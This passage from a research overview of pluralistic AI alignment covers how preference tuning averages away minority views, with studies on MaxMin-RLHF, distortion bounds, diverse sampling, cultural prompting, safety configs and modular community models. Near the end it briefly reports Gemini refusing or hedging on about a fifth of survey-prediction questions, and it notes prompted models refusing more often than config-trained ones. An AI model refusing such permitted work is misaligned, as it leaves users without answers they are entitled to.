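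Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretend to prefer the religious reply to the mixed one, the mixed reply's average drops to 40%, the religious reply's rises to 50%, and their favourite wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda elections are known for rewarding this kind of false ranking. An annotator paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but an organised group contributing to a public dataset might.

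The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any reply. Real datasets are finite and uneven, and a neural network tends to score similar replies alike, so a real reward model will only approximate a Borda ranking. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if people's departures from the average judgement are random in the same way for every reply. That condition seems more plausible for differences in clarity than for prayer, which some people want very much and others not at all.

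Comparisons are worst at capturing how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, American aid for students from poor families. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority avoids a small annoyance, but poorer students miss information they may need to afford college. Their paper also proves that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

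A reward model can at least flag disagreement. The method named in the paper's title predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. It was tested on the HH dataset, in which some comparisons record which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In one version of the method, differences between the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were pooled. A developer could use this to find contested prompts without knowing who the annotators were, but would still have to decide what the model should say.

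Tuned models often present more than one side of a disputed question. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 such questions, including whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The base model mostly took one side, and its answers varied more from one sample to the next. The chat model more often presented both sides in a single reply, and the average reply grew from 37 words to 412. The paper found that the chat model had lost little of the useful content in the base model's answers.

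This is good evidence that tuning doesn't simply delete less common views. It applies best to questions where the user wants an overview rather than comfort.

### Tuning for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower limit on how badly a single reward must serve some groups. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference, measured by the group's own rewards, between a model tuned for that group alone and the shared model. The gap is at least some constant times

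ε × (1 − the group's share of annotators) / β²

where ε measures how far the group's choices differ from other people's. In the two-reply example, the groups choose the secular reply at rates 80 points apart, so ε is 0.8. Multiplying by one minus the share gives 0.48 for the religious 40% and 0.32 for the secular 60%. The minority has the larger guaranteed loss, but the majority has one too.

The proof assumes that annotators fall into a fixed set of groups, that their choices follow Bradley-Terry, and that a reward is a weighted sum of bounded features. It applies only to a group that differs more from some comparison group than every other group does. It shows that a single reward can't be perfect for a sufficiently distinctive group, which is a narrower claim than Chakraborty and colleagues' term "impossibility result" suggests. Experiments are needed to measure how large the loss is in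 practice.

In their main experiment, GPT-4 played the part of annotators from two groups with different tastes. The researchers trained one reward model on the combined choices and measured how often it predicted each group's choice correctly:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
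| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A coin toss would score 50%. Most of the minority's loss occurs as the split of annotators goes from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, so tuning can fail to fit even a sizable group, as it did here with a third of the annotators.

The remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, tunes the model for whichever group is currently worst off. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the simulations, every annotator was in the right group after the fourth round. During tuning, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the chat model to raise that group's reward.

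The researchers tuned the chat model Tulu2-7B this way for three different pairs of groups. GPT-4 then compared the tuned models' replies with the original model's. For the minority groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 56 to 60% of comparisons, while ordinary tuning on a 10-to-1 mixture won 45 to 46%. The majority groups did no worse under MaxMin-RLHF than under ordinary tuning. The test used only 50 instructions, so any one difference could be due to chance, but the differences were in the same direction for all three pairs.

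Both groups can gain when their wishes are compatible. In a smaller test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text, and a review can be both. It is harder to satisfy both groups with a condolence message. If the secular and religious replies are the only options and the model starts with equal odds, MaxMin-RLHF produces each reply half the time, whether the religious group makes up 40% of users or 4%. The developer also has to decide how many groups to look for, and the method protects a group with hateful preferences as much as any other.

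### How much average satisfaction can tuning lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) set a less demanding standard, that tuning should give users high satisfaction on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction any permitted model could deliver to the average satisfaction the tuned model delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users may get only half the average satisfaction that was possible.

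They assume that each person values every reply somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula. Everyone shares the same sharpness, s, which determines how reliably they pick the reply they value more. With s at 2.2, a person picks a perfect reply over a worthless one 90% of the time. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

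(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

once the number of possible replies is large, even with unlimited data. For s = 2.2 the limit is 1.37, so the best guarantee is about 73% of the achievable satisfaction. If people pick the perfect reply 99% of the time, s is 4.6, the limit is 2.34, and the guarantee falls to 43%.

More decisive annotators make the guarantee worse because they hesitate less, and hesitation reveals how much people care. Someone who always picks their favourite makes the same choice whether they prefer it slightly or enormously.

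The proof works like the Pell Grant story. A small minority values one reply highly and the others not at all, while everyone else benefits slightly from every reply except that one. With the right group sizes, people split 50–50 on every pair of replies. The minority's preferred reply has the highest average satisfaction, but nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it from the others.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF and DPO do worse. For large s, their distortion is at least about twice the limit when the model may move freely away from its reference model, and it can grow exponentially with s when the model must stay close to it. The exponential case requires a preference dataset whose replies differ greatly from those the reference model tends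 to write. Developers sometimes tune on other models' replies, as the Apertus team did, but that alone doesn't show that the worst case occurs in practice.

The best worst-case guarantee also offers little protection to minorities. In the three-reply example, the secular reply beats each rival by 60 to 40, so unconstrained Nash learning would always give it, even to the 40% who rank it last. Ordinary RLHF would mostly give the mixed reply. Which of the two leaves people better off on average depends on how much the 60% mind the mixed reply, which the rankings don't measure.

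The guarantee can improve if the model is allowed to answer different groups differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that, as its data grow, approaches the same limit for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. It compares each group's satisfaction with the best single mixture of replies for that group. When nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite and the model is free to give it, distortion approaches 1. The data needed grow slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

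Brodkey and colleagues tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Values may divide people differently than coffee preferences do. The method also requires each user's group memberships, both in training and whenever the model runs. A company with user accounts may have that information, but whoever releases a downloadable model does not, so a deployer would have to supply it, perhaps through a system prompt or a separate adapter for each group.

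### Preferences that never enter the data

All these results assume that annotators could choose between replies that differ in the relevant way, but often they can't. Developers usually produce the candidate replies by ordinary sampling, running a model several times and letting chance vary the words. Zhang and colleagues examined typical sets of four such replies to the everyday prompts in their five-country survey. On average across the models, only 15% of the sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that leaned towards survival values.

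In the other 85% of sets, an annotator with traditional values would still choose a reply, perhaps the clearest of four secular ones. The reward model would learn about clarity from her choice, but not about faith. Sampling with more randomness didn't reliably help, because it changed the replies' wording more than their outlook.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by having one model write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, even though neither appears in the instruction. The models could evidently already write such replies but rarely did so by default.

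The researchers then tested whether better candidates change what a model can learn from tuning. They built three datasets using prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values. The first had candidates that Llama 3.3 produced by ordinary sampling, the second had PRISM's original candidates from 21 different models, and the third had candidates that Llama 3.3 wrote under the diversity instruction. GPT-4o simulated annotators who held particular values, such as traditional ones, and picked the reply in each set that best expressed those values.

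They used each version to steer two Llama chat models towards each of the four values in turn, with four methods:

- placing ten example prompts and chosen replies in the model's instructions
- supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies
- DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected replies
- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several of the model's replies to a prompt relative to one another.

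With ordinary candidates, none of the four methods steered the models effectively. Even when the candidates came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions on the target value only about as often as chance. A choice between four similar replies carries little information about any value. With diverse candidates from Llama alone, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90% of the time, and the examples in the instructions also worked better. Even secular and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, became easier to teach.

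GPT-4o supplied the preferences and graded the results in these tuning experiments, with no human participants. On a sample of 120 comparisons, it scored 86% against the researchers' labels for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one. Using the same judge throughout makes sense for comparing sets of candidates, but it leaves open whether people with traditional values would like the tuned replies, since they might find a model's version of tradition crude. Each run also trained for only one value. If annotators with opposite values had supplied the preferences together, the data would have captured their disagreement if the candidates were diverse, but the reward model would still have averaged it away.

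The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built with this kind of sampling, also makes disagreement easier to study. In the opening turn, annotators chose among three deliberately diverse replies and one ordinary Llama reply. The dataset keeps each person's choices together, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. Researchers can therefore check whether a 58% vote comes from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from widespread mild uncertainty, which they can't do with the anonymous HH dataset.

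Several comparisons per person can also help a method escape the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved, because patterns in one person's choices may reveal what that person cares about. The method has to use those patterns, so the limit still holds for standard RLHF and Nash learning, which ignore them.

### Choosing raters and combining their ratings

Even with varied replies, a developer must decide who judges them and what to do when the judges disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how much these decisions change the tuned model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without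 safety filtering. When several people rated the same reply, their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

Some of the disagreement was related to gender, race and politics. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds, not points on the scale.

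Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Feedback from women produced less toxic models than feedback from men. Feedback from liberals produced more emotionally aware models than feedback from conservatives, as did feedback from White participants compared with Black participants. The differences were only about 3 to 5 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. The results show that the choice of raters affects the model, but not that one group's feedback is better.

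The treatment of disagreement often mattered more. This table gives the change in toxicity compared with the untuned models, so a more negative number means less toxic replies:

| What the developer does with conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keeps every rating | −0.242 |
| Averages them | −0.229 |
| Takes the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Uses only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keeps only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

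The amount of data probably explains part of this. Keeping only unanimous cases discards most of the dataset, while keeping every rating gives roughly three times as many examples as a majority vote. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both leave about one rating per reply. Averaging still reduced toxicity considerably more, perhaps because one person's strong objection changes the average but is discarded in a majority vote.

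Finer rating scales also helped. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. The training method made a large difference too. In joint training for low toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. A releaser with a carefully balanced panel could therefore change the result more by switching algorithms than by replacing half the panel.

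Lower toxicity is a questionable measure of success in this study because men and women disagreed about what is toxic. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts on 85% of its scores, but it applies one standard to everybody, so a model that scores well could still seem rude to some groups and prim to others. People within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate models for men and women, for liberals and conservatives, or for different countries would therefore each still average over a lot of disagreement.

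## Can deployers steer one checkpoint with instructions alone?

Instructions can move a chat model towards a community's values, but usually only part of the way, and naming a group may change the model's answers a lot without making them match what the group's members think. The deployer only has to state the values in the system prompt, leaving the checkpoint, the file of weights the releaser published, unchanged. Extra training can make a model follow such instructions better, and a releaser could do that training once for all deployers.

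### What a deployer can write

The shortest instruction names a country or group, such as "Answer as a Catholic from Brazil would." A longer one lists norms, such as offering prayer to the bereaved. A deployer can also give example judgements, which pair past questions with the replies group members preferred, and leave the model to infer the pattern. The most detailed form is a written policy, like the rules a publisher gives its editors, or a constitution that a community has drafted.

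All four work by adding text before the reply, which changes the reply because a model's probabilities for the next word depend on all the text before it. The size of the change depends partly on the probabilities the model had after preference tuning. In the earlier example, the tuned model gave the secular consolation 96% of the time, or odds of 24 to 1. Suppose an instruction makes the religious reply ten times likelier relative to the secular one. A model that started with even odds would then give the religious reply 91% of the time, but the tuned model would still give the secular one 71% of the time. Real instructions don't multiply odds by a fixed number, but the same instruction could plausibly steer a base model easily and a chat model much less.

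### Naming a country

Early evidence for cultural prompting, or naming a country in the instructions, was encouraging. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, later extended to newer models), Tao, Viberg and colleagues asked five OpenAI models ten survey questions that place a country on the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression dimensions. For each of 107 countries and territories, they then told each model to answer as an average human being born and living there. With GPT-4o, the average distance between the model's position and the country's fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance shrank for 71% of the countries.

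The distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of Jordanians fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. GPT-4o's default answers already resembled those of Finns, so almost any change was likely to make the match worse.

In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that naming a country also shifts the answers of five open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss families. They then used DSPy, a program that searches for better prompts automatically, to bring the answers closer to the survey. The automatic prompts beat the handwritten one in most settings. Because the search aimed at survey answers, the gain may not carry over to tasks such as summarising documents, which Eren and colleagues leave for later work. In *The American Ghost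 in the Machine* (2025), cultural prompting brought seven of eight models closer to six countries overall but did worse than expected for France.

How the prompt uses the country matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in 13 combinations of language and country. They compared each answer with the spread of answers from people in that country, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible. Before any prompting, the models' English answers were 0.31 to 0.37 away. This table shows how much closer each prompt brought them, with negative numbers for answers that moved further away:

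| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in the local language, names no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| Says the user is from the country | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| Asks the model to answer as a person from there | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Asks how a person from there would answer | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

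The best prompts closed about a fifth of the gap. No prompt could close it completely, because the model gives one answer to a question on which people disagree. For Qwen, the only open-weight model of the four, the best prompt closed about a tenth. Telling the model where the user comes from, probably the most natural thing to put in a system prompt, helped little and slightly widened the gap for Qwen.

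In all 13 combinations, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were better at predicting a person's answer than at answering as that person. The models evidently encode more about a country's opinions than they use in role-play. Most of the gains were on questions about religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

A country label also tends to hide disagreement within the country. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models playing a national role gave much less varied answers than real respondents did, and even their average answers fell short of the target country's position.

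### Describing a community

A country is too broad a label for a parish or a patients' forum, so a deployer may prefer to describe the people it serves. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested how well 17 models use such descriptions. The communities were 6,919 Reddit forums, each devoted to a subject. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each forum's shared values from its 50 most upvoted posts and described the style of individual discussions from their top comments. The benchmark has 12,149 test items, each with about four candidate replies, and treats upvotes as the community's preferences.

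In the first task, the model reads the profile and a post, then picks the reply the community liked best. In the second, it predicts how support divides among all the replies. The third asks the model to write a reply in keeping with the community, and three AI judges compare it with other models' replies. The fourth works backwards, giving the model the replies and their support and asking which community they came from. These are some of the scores:

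| Model | Picks the favourite reply | Gets the favourite right when predicting support | Divergence from actual support | Identifies the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 26.1% | 0.246 | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.8% | 33.4% | 0.136 | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 0.136 | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 9.6% | 0.113 | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 32.3% | 0.131 | 84.3% |
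| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 34.5% | 0.114 | 82.2% |

Even the best model was right only 40.3% of the time, a modest improvement over the roughly 25% expected from picking one of four replies at random. Bigger models were not much better. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored only 1.5 percentage points higher on the first task than the 7-billion-parameter version, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 32-billion one.

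The divergence column measures how far the predicted shares are from the real ones, with 0 as a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest divergence, yet it picked the most popular reply less often than random guessing would. A model can evidently achieve low divergence while being poor at identifying what a community likes best. DeepSeek-R1 also had by far the highest rating for the replies it wrote. AI judges may therefore find a model's imitation of a community convincing even when the model is poor at telling what the community approves of.

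The high scores for identifying communities are misleading as well. When Lin and Wei removed the support figures and left only the text, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 94%. The models were mostly recognising a forum by its subject and vocabulary, and a model can identify a knitting forum this way without knowing which advice knitters prefer.

Richer descriptions helped every model that Lin and Wei tested with different profiles. Summaries worked better than basic forum information, and raw conversations worked best. Models did worse on small communities, whose values a general release is least likely to reflect. Upvotes are a noisy measure, though, since people also upvote jokes and early comments, and Lin and Wei had to estimate the votes from net scores. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

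### Training a model to learn from examples

Chat tuning may itself make models harder to steer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on tasks that require adapting to new information, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones. The chat version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. The chat versions usually did as well or better on tests of general ability, so they had not simply lost the ability to use examples. One explanation the researchers suggest is that tuning gives a model expectations too strong for a few examples to override.

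Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts again from the base model. It uses data from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, people's ratings of chatbot replies and random draws from known distributions. A training sequence usually opens with a description, followed by a series of inputs and outputs in random order, such as survey questions and one respondent's answers. The model learns to predict only the outputs. For each one, training minimises

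loss = −ln p(output | description, earlier examples, current input)

This loss is lowest when a model predicts the true share of people who give each answer. If 60% of people give one answer and 40% another, a model that predicts exactly those shares has an average loss of 0.67. A model that puts 96% on the majority answer has an average loss of 1.31, because its loss is large each time somebody gives the other answer. Preference tuning can push a model away from the true shares, as the 58% vote showed.

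On data sources absent from training, the Spectrum-tuned models predicted individuals' World Values Survey answers 2 to 4 percentage points more accurately than the chat versions given the same examples (42.6% versus 40.4% for Gemma). Their advantage was much larger in matching a population's spread of answers from a description alone, with an average divergence of 0.069, compared with 0.228 for the chat versions. But the unmodified base models scored 0.083, so most of that advantage comes from skipping ordinary chat tuning.

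Sorensen, Newman and colleagues found that their models generally did worse than chat versions on standard tests and often missed precise requirements such as "In five words." A deployer might sensibly use one of these models to estimate what a congregation thinks and a chat model to talk to its members.

### Following a written policy

A model given a written policy must follow it, whatever most people think. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a safety config, a plain-language description in the system prompt of the risky content a deployer allows. One config, for a games company, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, forbids alcoholic drinks.

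The researchers started with almost 40,000 prompts from two public safety datasets and sorted the risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violation. A deployer can allow any of the 256 combinations of these categories, and the researchers used ten templates to write the combinations as text configs. They paired every prompt with four configs, so that the same request was acceptable under some and unacceptable under others.

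GPT-4o and a version of it with its safety training removed then wrote replies. AI judges identified the risks in each reply, and a scoring rule added a small penalty for each allowed risk, a medium one for failing to address the request and a large one for each forbidden risk. A reply with no forbidden content could become the chosen example, paired with a higher-penalty reply as the rejected example. This produced 122,000 preference pairs for supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with the config as the system prompt.

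Unlike in ordinary preference tuning, a reply's score depends on the rules in the deployer's config. The same reply can be the better of two under one config and the worse under another, so the model has to use the config to identify the better reply.

To measure the result, the researchers multiplied each reply's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if it obeyed the config and −1 if it broke it. A refusal therefore scores 0. These are the averages for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model, with the share of replies that were helpful but broke the rules:

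| Method | Score, familiar configs | Score, new configs | Rule-breaking, familiar | Rule-breaking, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt | 0.182 | 0.091 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Config and five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Config after the extra training | 0.408 | 0.293 | 5.2% | 8.0% |

Compared with prompting alone, training roughly doubled the score on familiar configs and tripled it on new ones, while lowering general ability by about one point. Most of the gain came from refusing less. The trained model also broke the rules more often, so a deployer who considers one violation worse than many refusals might still choose the prompted model. On a separate set of 200 requests under five realistic configs, human graders judged 77% of the trained model's replies both helpful and compliant, and 8% helpful but in violation.

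Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues want the model's provider to review each config and give ordinary users only the configured version. That works for a hosted service but not for downloaded weights.

A deployer can also leave the chat model unchanged and check its replies with a second model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that label content according to a policy the deployer supplies and give their reasoning. The deployer can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining. The publisher could use such a model to catch a story that mentions wine, but would still need another model to write an acceptable replacement.

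OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects and for deployers with too few examples to train their own classifier. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model outscored GPT-5 on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, 46.3% to 43.2%. It still made many errors. TechInformed reports OpenAI's caution that a classifier trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that the models may be too slow or costly to check everything.

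### Training on national norms

A deployer who doesn't want to list a country's norms could use a model that has already learned them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CultureRL* with nine countries and a small Qwen2.5 chat model. They selected 62 World Values Survey questions whose most common answer differs between countries, and turned each of those answers into a statement of that country's norm. They used 500 questions per country as training prompts.

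For each question, the model writes several replies, and GPT-4o-mini compares them with the relevant norms. A reply scores +1 if it supports at least one norm, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

Zhao and colleagues measured how closely the model's answers matched each country's spread of survey answers, with 100 as a perfect match. Averaged over the nine countries, the original model scored 72.5. Adding relevant norms to its prompt raised this to 75.1, ordinary fine-tuning on all nine countries to 79.5, and CultureRL to 82.8. But adding norms to the prompt lowered the model's average score on tests of detecting hate speech and other offensive content from 41.2 to 31.6, while CultureRL raised it to 48.2.

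The survey supplied both the norms and the main test, so the 82.8 probably overstates how well the method would do on other questions. The reward also depends only on a country's most common answer, so it treats a bare majority and near-unanimity alike. One test question asked whether a person who had cut off their family entirely should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained for Iraq answered yes and cited the importance of family in Iraqi culture. The fine-tuned model it was compared with acknowledged that the person might feel conflicted and offered some considerations. Zhao and colleagues present the first reply as better because it is decisive and matches the majority, but it could be worse for an Iraqi who has left an abusive family.

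### Stereotype and fidelity

Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that matches the total but reverses both groups' answers also shows a weakness in tests of steering. The model responds to the group labels, and the difference between the groups is the correct size, 60 percentage points. A deployer would discover the error only by comparing each group's simulated answers with its members' real answers.

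Something similar may happen with Japan. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored three frontier models' advice on ten personal dilemmas against survey values in ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the survey values, most of all for Nigeria. Japan was the only country where it was more collectivist. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned a traditional image of Japan that no longer matches Japanese survey responses.

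A model can follow a rule and still introduce a stereotype. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the model with the Arab publisher's config wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea, as the publisher would want. But it also wrote that alcohol is prohibited in Arab and Islamic regions, which isn't true of Egypt or Lebanon.

More detailed descriptions of a person leave more room for error. In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) asked three frontier models to adopt viewpoints from Nepali debates about migration, each defined by a stance, a main motive, a value orientation and a mood. Human judges found that the models adopted single traits correctly 59 to 77% of the time but complete viewpoints only 33% of the time. Errors on single traits could account for much of this gap, since a model that got each of four traits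 right 68% of the time independently would get all four right only 21% of the time. The researchers found no sign that Western-sounding viewpoints were easier than Nepali ones, though their test was small.

A deployer who has tested a prompt only in English knows little about how it will work in Hindi, because results in one language may not hold in another. Bladon and Bent's scores for favouring China already suggested this. In the dilemma study, switching from English to a country's own language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* presented the same mental-health case in English and Chinese. In English, the models judged the depression more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Gemini also refused or hedged on about a fifth of Wedgwood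 and colleagues' prediction questions, and its refusal rates were high in certain languages.

The deployer also has to know which norms to write down, but organisations often can't fully explain their own. Weller and Barkett (2026, *Whose Alignment?*) reconstructed an unwritten policy from 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They estimated how much weight the court gave to 45 features of a case, such as delays or problems with legal counsel, then told ten models which features had strong, moderate or weak influence. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between the court's weights and those of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. Models that already resembled the court changed little. The method relies on a large record of past decisions, and a parish has no such archive of condolences.

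The same method barely worked on old German consumer credit decisions, where none of five models got above 0.21. This was partly because the lender had weighed applicants' sex, marital status and whether they were foreign workers. The models relied on these factors less and tended not to adopt the lender's weights. A bank that wanted to stop discriminating would have no reason to want a closer match.

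## Can values be supplied as separate parts?

Modular alignment combines a shared model, which supplies general ability, with exchangeable parts that each carry a community's values. A part may be a small separate model, an adapter, a tuned copy of the weights or a direction in the model's internal activity. A parish and a secular counselling line could use the same release with different parts attached. In several experiments, parts fitted groups better than a single tuned model did. But many of the tests used small or old models, and a simple prompt sometimes worked just as well.

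### Small models that comment before the main model answers

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, put the values into small community models. They took a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Mistral and trained six versions of it with adapters, using left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and social media. When a user asks a question, the community models write comments on it. A main model then uses the comments in one of three ways, one for each kind of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined:

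- For Overton pluralism, the main model reads all six comments and combines them into one reply.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested value or group and bases its reply on that comment.
- For distributional pluralism, it computes answer probabilities six times, once after reading each comment. The system averages the six results, weighting each community by its share of the population.

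Suppose the main model gives the religious consolation 90% of the time after reading a comment from a religious community and 10% of the time after reading one from a secular community. With weights of 40% and 60%, the average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%. The religious reply won the same share of votes in the earlier example, but after ordinary preference tuning it made up only about 4% of replies.

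The method doesn't change the main model's weights, so it also works with a hosted model whose token probabilities are available. In one test, the main model classified whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. The chat version of Llama 2 13B was right 52.2% of the time with the community models and 27.9% with a prompt for diverse values. ChatGPT, the stronger model, gained much less, scoring 73.0% with the community models and 65.9% with the prompt.

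The system also matched national survey answers better than the main models did alone. The improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as one would expect from mostly American training text. Feng and colleagues then added a community model for Africa, which brought the answers another 6.7% closer to those of Nigerians and Kenyans. Adding a community model for Asia brought the answers 5.2% closer to those of people in Japan and India. Neither addition worsened the fit for other countries, which is the main attraction of separate parts. However, a single part for all of Asia has to represent both Japan and India.

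The main model still strongly influences the reply. On average, its replies reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and 33.8% of the sentences in those replies contained material that no community model had supplied. A religious community could therefore train an excellent community model, and the main model could still often leave out its comments.

The parts can also add little. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same system on health questions, such as whether to refuse a vaccine, and measured how many of the relevant values each reply covered. With all eight chat models tested, a plain instruction to reflect diverse views scored higher than the community models. The instruction scored 40.6% with Gemma 7B and 32.2% with ChatGPT, compared with 22.2% and 18.1% for the community models. The community models were trained on political news and social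 media, so they probably had little useful to add on health topics such as kidney donation. The system did relatively better when the task was to match a population's distribution of answers.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained one small Qwen model to list many viewpoints instead of using separate parts. They rewarded it for covering the viewpoints in a reference set and for not repeating itself. It beat Modular Pluralism by 19.1% in relative terms, though it had an advantage because its training data and the main test data came from the same collection. A single small model is also faster than seven models working together. But its developer would have to train it again to add a community, whereas Feng and colleagues only had to attach another part.

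### Adapters chosen by the user's profile

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUMA* that conflicting values should not share the same weights. During training, each example produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to the weights. If one group's examples push the weights towards religious consolation and another's push them away from it, the corrections partly cancel. The model ends up with a bland average that suits neither group, which Sun and colleagues call mean collapse.

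They prove this for a simplified case. Imagine every possible reply as a point in space, with each group's preferred replies forming a bell-shaped cloud. If a model has to describe both clouds with a single bell curve, the best centre for that curve is

centre = p₁ × m₁ + p₂ × m₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares and m₁ and m₂ are the centres of their clouds. For two equal groups, replies at the midpoint are about 2 × exp(−d²/8) times as common as replies at either group's own centre, where d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. At a distance of 6, that is about 2%. The best single curve is therefore centred on replies that hardly anyone prefers.

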